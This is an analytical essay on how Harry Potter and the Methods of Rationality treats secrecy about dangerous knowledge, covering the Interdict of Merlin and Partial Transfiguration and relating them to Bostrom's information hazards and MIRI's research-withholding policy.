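# Secrecy about dangerous knowledge in Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

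## The novel, its author and the idea of an information hazard

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a work of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI safety researcher. It uses the characters and setting of J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter books. Yudkowsky published its 122 chapters, about 660,000 words in total, in instalments on FanFiction.Net from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015.

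Rowling's Harry is an orphan raised by an aunt and uncle who loathe magic. In Yudkowsky's version, the aunt instead married an Oxford professor of biochemistry, and the couple brought Harry up on science and science fiction. At eleven he learns that he is a wizard and goes to Hogwarts, the wizards' boarding school, determined to find out by experiment how magic works. The story covers his first year there.

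An early experiment is typical of the book. Harry suspects that the exact wording of spells is superstition and that a spell works because the caster believes in it. He gives a classmate a list of prank spells she has never studied, some with the correct instructions and others with one word or gesture changed, without telling her which are which. If belief made spells work, the altered ones should succeed as often as the originals, but they don't. For example, a spell for conjuring a glowing bat requires three vowels with durations in the ratio 3 to 1 to 2. At 3 to 1 to 1, the bat appears but doesn't glow. Harry had planned enough experiments to last until December, but the results refute their shared premise in about an hour.

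The classmate is Hermione Granger, a girl from a non-magical family who beats Harry in most lessons and becomes his research partner. Draco Malfoy, the son of a powerful wizard, has grown up believing that old wizarding families are superior; Harry befriends him and tries to make a scientist of him. Albus Dumbledore is the Headmaster of Hogwarts and by reputation the most powerful wizard alive. Minerva McGonagall, his deputy, teaches Transfiguration, the magic that temporarily turns one object into another. Professor Quirrell teaches defensive magic and becomes Harry's mentor. Harry discovers only near the end that Quirrell is Lord Voldemort, the dark wizard who killed Harry's parents and whose spirit now possesses Quirrell's body. Explaining what these characters hide from one another gives away the ending, so readers who want to avoid spoilers may prefer to read the novel first.

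The characters' opinions are not necessarily Yudkowsky's. Fanlore's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an entry in a wiki about fan works, reproduces a preface in which he vouches for the science but not for the characters' opinions, and adds that "Not everything the protagonist does is a lesson in wisdom". But he did want readers to learn from Harry. HPMOR's *More Info* page, on the novel's website, sets out the rule that the hero of this kind of fiction should succeed by thinking, in patterns that readers could adopt. A scene in which Harry or Dumbledore decides to hide a discovery is therefore good evidence that Yudkowsky had thought about the problem, but weaker evidence of what he would have recommended to a laboratory.

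### Yudkowsky and MIRI

Yudkowsky helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit formerly called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An old biography of Yudkowsky, attached to an e-book edition of the novel, describes the institute's aim as making a "maximally beneficial singularity" more likely and bringing it about sooner. "Singularity" here means the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and transforms the world. The wish to hasten it seems at odds with the later practice of withholding AI research, since people who withhold research usually hope to slow something down.

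Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, while capabilities research makes the systems more able, whatever they are used for. One result can serve both. A better theory of how a system comes to have goals might help an engineer give it good ones, but it might also help a rival build a stronger system without that care. An institute that works on alignment therefore has to decide whether to share its findings. In 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them.

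The novel was linked to the institute from the start. Yudkowsky promoted the institute in the notes that accompanied new chapters, according to Fanlore, and offered readers faster publication if donations reached a target. In his 2012 book *Singularity Rising*, the economist James D. Miller, who had donated to the institute, called the novel an excellent marketing strategy. It found a large audience among readers of LessWrong, the blog on human rationality where Yudkowsky had set out most of his ideas, and among effective altruists, who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many AI safety researchers have come from these two groups.

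### What an information hazard is

Much of the vocabulary for discussing dangerous knowledge comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His draft *Information Hazards* (2009), which predates the novel, defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that does harm or enables someone to do harm.

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it excludes a false rumour that a poison is a medicine, even though such a rumour can kill people. It includes information that "might spread", so an unpublished recipe in a locked drawer can already be a hazard. The information can cause harm directly or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom's examples of the latter include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and he points out that a capable developer may need only an idea, such as using fission to make a bomb.

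Calling a discovery an information hazard identifies one harm that releasing it could do. It doesn't settle whether to keep the discovery secret, though people sometimes use the term as if it did. The decision also depends on what everyone else would gain from the discovery and on whether hiding it would work. Bostrom catalogued ways in which knowledge can hurt, but he expressly left open how common or serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowing. He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment can infer that the idea is valuable.

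People also withhold information for reasons other than danger. Courts keep facts from jurors to preserve their impartiality, and medical researchers don't tell patients who has received the placebo. Harry similarly refused to tell Hermione which spells he had altered because he was protecting the experiment.

In a video script for the educational channel Rational Animations, Liu and Writer distinguish knowledge that harms the person who has it from knowledge that lets that person harm others, through malice or incompetence. They draw on a 2020 lecture by Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford. Yudkowsky calls the second kind of knowledge an "exfohazard". Liu and Writer's example from AI is knowledge that would make it easier to build a powerful, uncontrolled system before anyone has worked out how to align one. On that view, an alignment researcher can create a hazard by publishing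 something useful.

### Four reasons for keeping a secret

Characters in HPMOR keep secrets for at least four reasons: to prevent mass harm, to protect people from knowledge that would harm them, to preserve surprise, and to keep a promise. A good argument for keeping one kind of secret often doesn't apply to another.

One motive for secrecy is the fear of mass harm, that knowledge will let someone do damage on a very large scale once it spreads. The novel's grandest safeguard against this is the Interdict of Merlin, a magical rule under which knowledge of powerful spells can pass only from one living mind to another. As Harry explains to Draco in HPMOR's *Chapter 23*, someone who finds a powerful wizard's notes will not be able to make sense of them. The good character of the people who learn a dangerous secret offers only limited comfort, because a careless friend can cause a catastrophe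 as surely as an enemy can. The risk depends on how many people know the secret and how likely each is to make a mistake. The secret must also be kept for as long as the danger lasts, which may be forever.

A narrower kind of hazard harms the person who learns the secret. The Patronus Charm repels Dementors, creatures that drain happiness and life, and Harry finds a stronger form of it once he understands what Dementors are. Someone who learns his secret may lose the ability to cast the ordinary charm. Liu and Writer would class this as a "state of mind" hazard, which, like a spoiler, harms only someone who doesn't already know the relevant information. In *Chapter 46* Quirrell asks for the secret, and Harry reflects that Quirrell cannot cast the ordinary charm anyway. Harry therefore has no reason to refuse on those grounds, but he still does, because "you couldn't untell a secret" and he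 wants time to think. That caution could apply to any disclosure, since someone who stays silent can still speak later. If harm to the knower were the whole problem, though, a fair warning would often be enough, because each person could then choose whether to hear the secret.

When secrecy serves to preserve surprise, the knowledge itself may be harmless to the public. In Chapter 28 of HPMOR, Harry demonstrates Partial Transfiguration, which changes part of an object without changing the rest. Wizards had thought this impossible. Neither Dumbledore nor McGonagall can think of any reason why it should be more dangerous than ordinary Transfiguration, but Dumbledore asks Harry to hide it because an ability that nobody believes in may prove to be his "critical advantage" against Voldemort. This kind of secrecy requires an opponent, and it is useful only until the opponent finds out or the fight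 ends. The secret can also be shared fairly widely with allies who can keep it. Dumbledore lets Hermione share this one on condition that she swears not to reveal it.

A promise can bind someone to silence about a fact that endangers nobody. Draco believes that wizards have grown weaker because they marry outside the old families, and Harry persuades him to help test this. Harry reasons that if magic requires two copies of a single inherited factor, a Squib (someone with wizarding ancestry who cannot cast spells) has one copy. About a quarter of the children of two Squibs should then be wizards. Draco has found 28 such children, of whom six were wizards, and the theory predicts seven. Harry concludes that magical blood does not dilute, which refutes the doctrine behind Draco's family's politics. Draco is distraught, and Harry assures him that he will tell no one "without consulting you first".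 Some weeks later, Hermione is losing heart because her research with Harry has found nothing. Harry still cannot mention the one discovery that would encourage her, though Draco could release him from the promise.

Real secrets are often kept for more than one of these reasons. A government with a new weapon may fear both that others will copy it and that an enemy will prepare for it. Asking what would justify disclosure helps to separate the two concerns. A reliable defence against the weapon would weaken the argument that secrecy prevents mass harm. The end of the war would remove the need for surprise but would not change the risk of mass harm.

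### Anticipating a norm and causing one

Readers can easily confuse the claim that HPMOR anticipated the later AI safety norm of withholding dangerous research with the claim that it helped bring that norm about.

To have anticipated MIRI's policy, the novel must predate it and share its reasoning. The date is mostly straightforward. Yudkowsky recalled, in remarks quoted by Fanlore, that he wrote 365,000 words in the first nine months and slowed down sharply after Chapter 63. The chapters in which Harry makes his promise to Draco, shows Dumbledore Partial Transfiguration and refuses to tell Quirrell the Patronus secret therefore date from 2010, some eight years before MIRI announced its policy. However, Yudkowsky warned readers on HPMOR's website that he might have edited chapters after posting them, particularly in response to complaints he thought justified. The present text is therefore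 good evidence of what happens in a scene but weaker evidence of its original wording. An argument that depends on a particular phrase needs to be checked against an archived copy.

The harder test is whether a character withholds knowledge for the same reason that later researchers gave. Secrecy alone is not enough to make a scene an anticipation of secrecy at AI laboratories, since Bostrom observed in a footnote that forbidden knowledge is a common theme in literature and in many mythologies. If the researchers' reason was mass harm, then Dumbledore's plea for secrecy about Partial Transfiguration fails the test despite its early date, because he wants to catch one enemy off guard. A scene in which Harry hides something from well-meaning people because one of them might cause a disaster would come much closer. Even a clear anticipation would not make the novel the origin of the idea, because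 Bostrom's draft came first.

Showing that the novel caused anything would require testimony from someone who shaped a policy, or a document that cites the novel as a source for it. Resemblance and timing are not enough, because Yudkowsky both wrote the book and helped to found MIRI. Opinions he already held could have produced the fiction and the policy separately, and the two would then look alike even if nobody at MIRI had read the book. The overlap between the novel's readers and the people who work on AI safety shows only that influence was possible. A researcher's joke about the Interdict of Merlin would also be weak evidence, since people like to borrow names from a favourite book for decisions they made for other reasons. A participant's account of changing their mind because of the novel would be much stronger evidence, ideally if they wrote it at the time.

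## The Interdict of Merlin: how the rule works, what it prevents and what it costs

The Interdict of Merlin is the most sweeping form of secrecy in the novel. It binds every wizard like a law of nature, whether or not they agree with it, while other secrets last only as long as somebody chooses to keep them. When Harry brings it up in Chapter 23, Draco hits himself on the forehead because he already knew that powerful spells have to come from a living teacher but hadn't thought about how that would affect their research.

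The Interdict of Merlin only prevents strangers from learning powerful spells from a page without anyone's consent. It does not apply to ordinary magic, and Hermione learns sixteen spells just by reading about them. A wizard can still discover a powerful spell, use it, write about it and teach it to any number of pupils. But the spell's survival depends on an unbroken chain of people who know it, each of whom decides whom to teach. If the last of them dies without teaching it to anyone, the spell is lost until somebody rediscovers it, even if a library holds a complete description.

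### Why wizards are weaker than they used to be

Harry and Draco come across the Interdict while investigating why wizards can no longer match the magic of the people who founded Hogwarts some eight hundred years ago. Draco's family blames marriage with Muggles, people who have no magic. Harry writes down six possible explanations and has rejected five by the end of the chapter.

| Possible explanation | Harry's verdict |
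|---|---|
| Magic itself is fading | False: magical creatures are as strong as ever |
| Wizards are having children with Muggles and Squibs | False: the children of Squib couples don't fit |
| Wizards are losing the knowledge of powerful spells | The only explanation left |
| Diet, or something else in childhood, makes wizards grow up weaker | Unlikely: first-year students cast the same spells as they did centuries ago |
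| Muggle technology interferes with magic | Unlikely: magical creatures show no sign of it |
| Stronger wizards have fewer children | False for the same reason as the theory about Muggles and Squibs |

In his own experiment, Harry looked for old spells whose instructions survive but which nobody can cast any more. Finding some would have meant that wizards, or magic itself, had weakened, while finding none would have suggested that the instructions had disappeared. He found none, but the Interdict means that this result reveals very little. Books can't preserve a powerful spell in usable form, and no teacher would bother to pass on a spell that had stopped working, so uncastable spells would be missing from the record under either explanation. The damage done by the rule is also hard to measure, because a lost spell leaves nothing that a historian could understand.

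Draco questions the castle's oldest talking portraits about the spells first-year students cast in their day. He recognises about half of them, and the others sound no more powerful than modern ones. Harry gives this little weight, since bloodlines might have lost only their capacity for powerful magic.

To find out whether magic is fading or wizards are getting weaker, Harry asks what magic affects apart from wizards, and Draco suggests magical creatures. They question a twelfth-century man in a portrait, but English has changed so much that a fourteenth-century woman and then a seventeenth-century man have to relay his answers. Dementors, dragons and phoenixes turn out to be as formidable now as they were then. Harry realises that the creatures that needed the most magic might have died out, leaving only the hardier ones to ask about, so he asks for the most powerful creatures known in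 the past. Only one species on the list is unfamiliar, and it disappeared because someone exterminated it.

### The Squib couples

The test of bloodlines depends on how magic is inherited. If many genes each contributed a little magic, as many genes contribute to height, two Squibs would mostly have Squib children and occasionally a wizard, probably a weak one. Strong families that married outsiders would slowly lose their strength. Harry's one-gene theory predicts that a quarter of the children of two Squibs will be wizards. He insists on stating this before he sees Draco's figures, so that Draco will know he hasn't fitted the theory to the data.

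Harry doesn't calculate how strong the evidence is from Draco's sample, which has six wizards among 28 children. If every child has a one in four chance of being a wizard, seven is the most likely total and six is the second most likely, with a probability of about 16%. If "now and then" meant one child in twenty, six or more wizards would turn up in only about two of every thousand such samples. But if it meant one child in six, the expected total would be between four and five, and six would be unsurprising. The data refute the theory that wizard children of Squibs are rare, but they can't establish that the proportion is exactly a quarter.

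The sample is also rough. The first five portraits Draco asked knew nobody suitable, so he went through acquaintances of their acquaintances until he found some who would admit to being friends with Squibs. A wizard born to two Squibs may well be easier to remember than a Squib born to two Squibs.

Harry's inference has a larger gap. One gene could decide whether a person is a wizard while others affect how strong the wizard becomes, in which case strength could still be diluted. Draco counted wizards but didn't measure their power, so his figures can't rule this out. Harry has to rely instead on his earlier observations that Hermione, whose parents are both Muggles, was outperforming everyone in class, and that Hogwarts has no separate lessons for students from old families.

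Harry concludes that wizards are losing knowledge, and he promises not to reveal this without consulting Draco. No test supports the conclusion directly, because the Interdict spoiled the only one that might have. Harry reached it by elimination, and a seventh explanation that neither boy thought of could have survived every test. He doesn't blame the Interdict for the loss, but the pattern is consistent with that explanation. First-year spells, which books can teach and every student learns, have survived eight centuries intact, while the magic that only a living teacher can pass on has dwindled.

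### How a chain of teachers breaks

Even conscientious teachers would lose spells this way. The novel gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose that one wizard in each generation knows a certain spell and has a 90% chance of handing it on. Over eight hundred years, or 32 generations of 25 years, the spell would have about a 3% chance of surviving (0.9^32 ≈ 0.034). Half of all such spells would be lost within seven generations. A spell would have even odds of lasting all 32 only if each holder had about a 98% chance of handing it on.

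The earlier estimate assumes that only one wizard holds the spell. With twenty independent lines of teachers, each as unreliable as before, the chance that at least one line survives rises to about 50%. The Interdict permits this, since a wizard may teach a powerful spell to a whole class. But although such a spell survives only through teaching, a wizard who thinks it dangerous, or values it as an advantage over rivals, will want few pupils.

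In Yudkowsky's story, Salazar Slytherin, one of the founders of Hogwarts, shortened the chain by leaving his secrets with a basilisk, a giant serpent that lives for centuries. In Rowling's books, he leaves the basilisk in a hidden chamber so that his heir can use it to kill students from non-magical families. In Chapter 49 of Yudkowsky's version, Quirrell asks Harry why Slytherin would have left a monster behind when he could have written his secrets down. The answer is that the Interdict rules out writing but allows a living mind, such as the serpent's, to pass the secrets on. They then need only two handovers, from Slytherin to the serpent and from the serpent to an heir. If each handover has a 90% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 81%.

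Attentive readers could have predicted this from Chapter 12. When Harry tries on the Sorting Hat, which assigns new students to their houses, he hears a message in the language of snakes. A set of annotations with the joke title *ph'nglui mglw'nafh J. K. Rowling wgah'nagl fhtagn* identifies the message as a spell that Slytherin left on the hat. The message tells anyone who wants Slytherin's secrets to speak to his snake.

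Slytherin's precaution makes sense only if the Interdict was already in force in his lifetime. The founders of Hogwarts must therefore have worked their great magic under the rule, so the decline since then looks gradual rather than sudden.

The serpent also removes a safeguard, because a human teacher can refuse a pupil who seems cruel or reckless. Slytherin could require his heir to speak the language of snakes, but he could not judge the character of someone born centuries after his death. The heir was Voldemort, and according to Quirrell, who is secretly Voldemort himself, he learned what the serpent knew and then killed it so that nobody else could learn it.

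In the *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, February 2015* (2015), a reader speculated that a wizard who could copy his own mind would also get round the Interdict, since the copy would be a living mind that already had his knowledge. The rule depends on people dying, so anything that makes minds last longer or multiplies them weakens it.

### What Merlin feared, and what he gave up

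*Chapter 80* gives Merlin's reasons at the start of Hermione's trial before the Wizengamot, the wizards' parliament and high court. Wars had destroyed every older place of power except the hidden ones. Merlin gathered the most powerful wizards left in the world, conjured the Wizengamot's hall and awed them into accepting him as their chief. The Seers, who foretell the future, still predicted that this would not be enough to prevent "the end of the world and its magic". So Merlin sacrificed his life, his wizardry and his time to lay the Interdict.

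The narrator tells all this as legend, with phrases such as "the story goes", and later adds that Lucius Malfoy, Draco's father, would tell it differently and that people in Asia tell other tales. That remark follows an account of Merlin's successors and may apply only to them, but even without it, nothing in the novel confirms Merlin's motive.

What was lost under the Interdict is easier to establish, because the trial takes place in a hall that no wizard now knows how to build. Its dark stone walls could pass undamaged through the heart of a nuclear explosion. If Merlin's aim was to prevent catastrophe, this was an odd thing to lose, since a civilisation that expects terrible weapons would want more buildings like it. A rule that restricts magic according to its power will suppress protective magic along with destructive magic.

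In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, the pseudonymous reviewer su3su2u1 used this drawback as an objection to the whole book. One of the novel's major themes is that scientists need to hide dangerous discoveries, yet it portrays secrecy as having held back the wizarding world. The reviewer argued that secrecy may even be why wizards haven't already ended death and made thousands of philosopher's stones. This describes the tension fairly, but the two ideas needn't contradict each other. Merlin could have been right to restrict knowledge despite this drawback if the alternative really was the end of the world.

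It is very hard to know whether the Interdict was worth it. Wizards can see what they lost, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. The world's survival is equally consistent with Merlin having saved it and with it never having been in danger. Wizards do have evidence that real societies lack, because prophecies in the novel contain real information about the future, but prophecies are easy to misread. Dumbledore, who has access to all of them, takes some to be about himself when they are about Quirrell.

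### What Yudkowsky has said since

Yudkowsky has said a good deal more about the Interdict outside the novel. Fan fiction readers use "Word of God" for an author's ruling on something the text leaves open. Yudkowsky calls some of his own explanations "Opinion of God", meaning that they aren't true of the story until the story confirms them. His later remarks show how he thinks about the Interdict, but readers can reject them.

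In *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, a 2025 conversation with Gretta, Yudkowsky said Merlin acted because wizards were discovering, passing on and popularising too much destructive magic, and civilisation was starting to totter. He credited this explanation to the novel, but the legend in Chapter 80 mentions only wars and prophecies. The difference matters to anyone who reads the Interdict as a comment on research, because in the interview Merlin responds to the spread of dangerous knowledge, which his rule slows, rather than to a forecast of disaster, as in the legend.

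Yudkowsky then fitted the Interdict into a much longer history, the Nested Nerfing Hypothesis, which he imagined Harry and his friends would eventually have worked out. "Nerfing" is gamers' slang for weakening something too powerful. In this theory, magic must have come first, because a magical universe could produce an ordinary-looking one with a spell, but an ordinary universe could not produce magic. Unchecked magic destroys things, so someone casts a spell to restrain it, or perhaps one arises by itself. The restraint has flaws, so magic leaks back in and people learn to exploit it, until the danger returns and someone imposes another restraint.

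On this account, the laws of physics are an early restraint, but thinking beings escape it because they are naturally magical. Somebody therefore creates a "Muggle chromosome", which builds a brain circuit that uses a person's own magic to cancel itself out. Mutations damage the chromosome, and wizards reappear. They build Atlantis, become extremely powerful and erase themselves from time. Further mutations produce the medieval wizards, whose magic also grows too strong. Merlin responds with the Interdict, but the serpent provides a way around it.

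The Muggle chromosome reverses Harry's genetic theory. He thought that wizards had two copies of something that Muggles lacked. In Yudkowsky's version, Muggles have two working copies of something that wizards lack, and Squibs presumably have one. A quarter of the children of two Squibs would still be wizards, so Draco's data can't distinguish between the theories. But the new theory explains why wizards with recent Muggle-born ancestry are more likely to have Squib children, a fact that Draco could have offered and that Harry would at first have dismissed. Their copies of the chromosome may be only slightly damaged, and an intact one can sometimes result when a parent's two copies exchange segments. The believers in pure blood would then have noticed a real pattern but misunderstood its cause.

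If the hypothesis were part of the story, people could expect less of the Interdict. Each earlier restraint held for a time and then failed, so Merlin would have given his successors some centuries to find something better. However, the hypothesis is poor evidence about anything beyond the novel, as Yudkowsky readily admitted. He described the exercise as making up reasons after the fact, and said the only real explanation for this system of magic is that Rowling invented it for a children's book.

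### Dangerous books

Readers soon noticed an apparent hole in the rule. Tom Riddle, the student who became Voldemort, learned from a book the ritual for making a horcrux, a device that a wizard creates by committing murder and that protects its maker from death. If the Interdict keeps powerful magic out of books, he should not have been able to understand what he read.

Yudkowsky replied to this kind of question online, again saying that he did not regard his answer as canon. He suggested that the Interdict applies to secrets that could lead, directly or indirectly, to wide-scale catastrophe. A horcrux requires a murder and makes one wizard very hard to kill, which is appalling but not a wide-scale catastrophe. This reply works only if "indirectly" is read fairly narrowly, because a Voldemort who cannot die is close to a wide-scale catastrophe himself. Yudkowsky also thought that the Interdict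 might cover Harry's secret about the Patronus Charm, even though nobody could use it to cause an explosion.

This test differs from the one in Chapter 23, which depends on how powerful the spell is. The two will often agree, but Yudkowsky's own examples show that they can give different results. He named the art of raising Hogwarts as knowledge that nobody could record and that wizards therefore lost. Raising a school is not catastrophic, so the example fits his definition only if the same art could also have served some far more dangerous purpose. That is possible, since a wizard who can raise a castle can presumably do other things on that scale.

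Other readers proposed that Riddle learned the ritual from Slytherin's serpent, but Yudkowsky's answer rules that out for the original version of the spell. A better suggestion is that the threshold depends on the learner. An author could write a trail of hints, each of which lets a good reader work out enough to understand the next. Most such trails would fail, but Riddle was brilliant and could have worked out what was missing. This keeps the story consistent but weakens the Interdict, which would then keep dangerous magic from ordinary readers but not from the most capable. Bostrom's observation that a capable developer may need only an idea suggests the same weakness.

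The Interdict doesn't stop people from writing or printing recipes for the philosopher's stone, but a recipe that a reader can follow is presumably false or not powerful enough to fall under the rule. The Interdict can also reveal that a secret exists, even while it hides the contents. When a competent reader can't make sense of a famous wizard's notes, the reader has good reason to suspect that they describe something important, and can look for a living person who knows it.

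### Is the rule just convenient?

A sceptical reader could say that Yudkowsky needed the Interdict for his plot. Harry is very clever and has access to a large magical library, so without some such rule he could try to gain enormous power by reading. The text never states exactly which spells the rule covers, so Yudkowsky can apply it only when it suits the plot. In a review of the novel, su3su2u1 makes a similar complaint about its magic in general, citing the fantasy writer Brandon Sanderson's principle that authors can satisfyingly resolve conflicts with magic only to the extent that readers understand it. The reviewer objects that Yudkowsky rarely explains the rules but still uses magic to solve his characters' problems.

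The Interdict is a better invention than its vagueness suggests. It makes Harry's life harder, beginning with the experiment it ruins, and Yudkowsky follows its consequences even where he didn't need to. It gives Slytherin a sensible motive for leaving a monster under a school. Even su3su2u1, who gave the novel one and a half stars out of five, praised this as a clever reworking of Rowling.

The Interdict's convenience is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use it as a model for policy. It separates dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge without anyone having to judge which is which. Merlin had to impose it only once, nobody has to enforce it, and almost nobody can defy it. People who propose binding limits on AI research have to find institutions that can judge what is dangerous, enforce the limits and keep them in place, and those institutions will make mistakes that a magical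 rule would not.

### Who ends up with the power

When magic can't be learned from books, students depend on whoever is willing to teach them. At the end of Chapter 23, for example, Draco is furious at what the tests have shown. He casts a torture spell on Harry's hand and locks him in a classroom, and Harry can undo neither spell. Even in pain, Harry points out that Draco owes this advantage to early practice, not stronger blood. These spells may be too minor for the Interdict to cover, but the rule would increase the same advantage among adults. Old families would teach their best magic to their own children, and the results would look much like inherited strength. The Interdict may therefore have helped to sustain the belief in stronger blood that Harry and Draco had just refuted.

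Voldemort is a much worse case. Once he had killed the serpent, he could use Slytherin's secrets against people who had no way to study them or prepare a defence. One could argue that the Interdict still helped, because Slytherin would otherwise have left a book that any number of Voldemorts might have read, and one such enemy is better than fifty. But fifty readers would probably have included some decent people, who could have warned others or looked for countermeasures. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether the secrets are more useful for attack or for defence, and nobody but Voldemort could find that out after the serpent died.

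Defenders of the rule can also argue that power held by a few people is tolerable if those people choose their successors well. Merlin's own office works this way. Each Chief Warlock, the head of the Wizengamot, passes a short stone rod to a chosen successor, and their most important duty is to pick someone who is good and can recognise goodness in others. The narrator of *Chapter 80* concedes that one would expect such a chain to go wrong at least once over the centuries. Supporters of Dumbledore, who now holds the rod, say it never has, but Lucius Malfoy disagrees.

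## Partial Transfiguration: a discovery made, checked and then hidden

Partial Transfiguration stays hidden only because Harry, Hermione, McGonagall and Dumbledore agree to keep quiet about it, whereas the Interdict hides powerful magic regardless of what anyone wants. Chapter 28 of HPMOR follows the discovery from a list of ideas to their agreement, and much of the chapter is about unsupervised experiments.

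When the episode begins, Harry and Hermione have been researching magic for less than a month and are near the bottom of a list of things to Transfigure. Hermione has just failed to turn a sugar pill into a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Transfiguration wears off, so nobody could safely have swallowed the pill. Harry had planned to give it to a non-magical laboratory, where scientists might work out its composition before it changed back, without learning that magic was involved. He decides that he and Hermione probably can't make things that don't exist yet.

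Without telling even Hermione, Harry had already tried the far more ambitious task of Transfiguring a desktop factory that would build objects atom by atom, as the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed. That didn't work either. He hadn't tried to make tiny machines that copy themselves because he thought that would be insane.

The last item on the list is carbon nanotubes, which are sheets of carbon atoms rolled into tubes. Harry says they are a hundred times as strong as steel and a sixth of the weight. He ties a thread between two plastic rings and superglues the joins so that the whole thing counts as one object. Hermione asks whether the material is safe, and Harry says he doesn't see why not, since it is only graphite, like the stuff in pencils. She Transfigures the thread into nanotubes with a diamond ring at each end. Harry hangs all his weights from it, a hundred kilograms in total,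 and it holds.

The success doesn't cheer Hermione, who says that any witch could make the thread and that children don't discover things adults have missed. Harry is stung and promises to find something no grown wizard can do.

### How Harry found it

Harry lists every limit on magic he can remember and marks the ones that make the least scientific sense. He gives priority to limits that a wizard who knew no science probably wouldn't question, then looks for ways to overcome them. There are few wizards, and fewer who know any science, so he expects some easy discoveries remain.

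Harry starts by trying to turn the air in front of his wand into a paperclip. Nothing happens, and he concedes that this limit may be reasonable, since the molecules of a gas may never hold still long enough to take a new form. He then moves on to a rule he resents, that a wizard can Transfigure only whole objects. When Draco locked him in a classroom, this rule kept him from turning a thin ring of the wall into sponge and punching out the stone inside it, because he would have had to change the whole wall.

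The rule that wizards can only transfigure whole objects strikes Harry as absurd because nothing in physics corresponds to a solid object. An eraser is a collection of atoms, and so is any part of it. Transfiguration uses no words or gestures, only the caster's idea of the new form, so Harry suspects that wizards can't transfigure part of an object because they think of objects as wholes. His earlier experiment with Hermione refuted a similar theory about belief, but it tested spells that depended on exact words and gestures, so the caster's thoughts could still matter in Transfiguration.

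Harry presses his wand to a pink eraser and tries to turn one spot into steel. Thinking of the eraser as atoms doesn't work. He reminds himself that the eraser he sees is a picture in his own brain, and then that physics has no separate law for erasers, only for the particles inside them. Neither thought helps. He then uses quantum mechanics to picture the eraser as one factor in a vast mathematical function, no more a separate thing than the 3 inside the number 6. The spot is then a slightly smaller factor, but it still won't change.

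Harry finally succeeds by using timeless physics, a way of formulating quantum mechanics in which time is not a basic ingredient of the world. In this picture, one state contains rubber, another contains steel, and people experience the relation between them as before and after. Harry imagines the wand enforcing that relation, rather than changing rubber into steel over time, and a bright patch of metal appears on the eraser.

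Harry is too sure that he needed timeless physics. He tried one mental picture after another on the same eraser, growing angrier and more practised, and he had decided in advance that the obstacle must be in his mind. One of the earlier pictures might have worked with more effort. A second wizard would have to try a different picture to settle the question, and the secrecy that followed ruled out almost everyone who could have done so.

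### The danger Hermione saw

While Harry works, Hermione sits down to lunch feeling that she has missed something, and begins to recite the safety rules for Transfiguration. They forbid turning anything into a liquid or a gas, or into anything that looks like food or goes inside a human body. Transfigured matter eventually changes back, even inside someone who has breathed it in or swallowed it. The attempt at a pill clearly broke the rules. The nanotubes broke none that she can name, but their tiny fibres might have come loose, and she and Harry had never asked a teacher.

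She runs back, orders Harry out of the room and cancels the spell from the doorway, and a hundred kilograms of metal crash to the floor. Then she asks him whether he feels healthy.

At first Harry can't see what they did wrong. Hermione explains that she asked whether the Transfiguration was safe and *he* answered. He knew a fair amount about graphite, but not what Transfigured graphite would do in somebody's lungs. Hermione was the only check on the experiment, and she had relied on the word of the person who most wanted to do it.

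Harry suggests not telling McGonagall, and Hermione agrees. She had already planned to keep quiet about the pill in case the school banned them from Transfiguration. Severe punishment for unsafe experiments makes students less likely to report them. The secret protects only Harry and Hermione, and it prevents McGonagall from learning about a gap in her rules that she could have closed before another student with a chemistry book found it.

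Hermione wants to stop their research altogether, arguing that it is even less safe if they really can discover new things. She begs Harry not to continue alone, and privately dreads that she may have to decide whether to report him to Professor Flitwick, the head of her house. They agree to study for now and to ask a professor before trying anything new.

Harry kept the desktop factory to himself, so Hermione could not object and no teacher could stop him, although it had the greatest potential for disaster of all his experiments in the chapter. He relied only on his own judgement in deciding that the factory was acceptable and self-copying machines were not, and he had relied on the same judgement in deciding that the nanotubes were safe.

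### The test behind wards

Harry keeps his side of the bargain and goes to McGonagall. Dumbledore has told her to come to him if Harry ever claims to be able to do something impossible, so she orders Harry to say nothing more until they reach the Headmaster's private workroom. The secrecy begins before either adult knows what the discovery is. If Harry had named it straight away, McGonagall would have dismissed it as ignorance and not gone to Dumbledore.

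Neither McGonagall nor Dumbledore can follow Harry's explanation. McGonagall thinks the idea is a contradiction, because a metal ball that is half glass has a different form as a whole, so changing half of it is changing the whole. Dumbledore asks her to suppose that it is possible anyway. The worst she can think of is something strange where the changed part meets the rest, but an ordinary Transfiguration into an object made of two materials would produce the same boundary. Their failure to think of any danger is not very reassuring, since they can barely imagine the technique, and their precautions matter more than their opinion.

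Dumbledore chooses what he calls the second degree of caution. He and McGonagall strap Harry into a chair inside a shell of force with its own air supply, with only his wand sticking out. Detection webs are set up to detect Transfigured material in the air. If anything shows signs of catching fire, they can launch it through one skylight, and Harry will leave by another. McGonagall tells Harry that these are ordinary precautions for a Transfiguration nobody has tried before.

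The metal ball is so large that Harry should need at least half an hour to Transfigure it, but within minutes he has turned a patch of it to glass. After half an hour of trials on other objects, McGonagall is satisfied that the results behave like any other Transfiguration.

The two experts treat Harry's discovery as an untested idea because he doesn't tell them about the eraser. When Dumbledore asks whom he has discussed it with, Harry admits to telling one student, and McGonagall scolds him for it. The omission does no harm this time, but a reviewer who knew about an uncontained trial would want to examine everybody who had been in the room. Afterwards Harry tells Hermione that he owes her a very big apology, apparently because he has seen from the air supply and the skylights what professionals consider ordinary care.

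### Why Dumbledore hides it

Dumbledore asks for secrecy only after the tests have gone well, and he lets Harry keep practising, turning glass into steel and back with Hermione as his spotter. This suggests that the two teachers aren't trying to suppress a dangerous technique. If Dumbledore feared the technique itself, he probably wouldn't send two children away to practise it.

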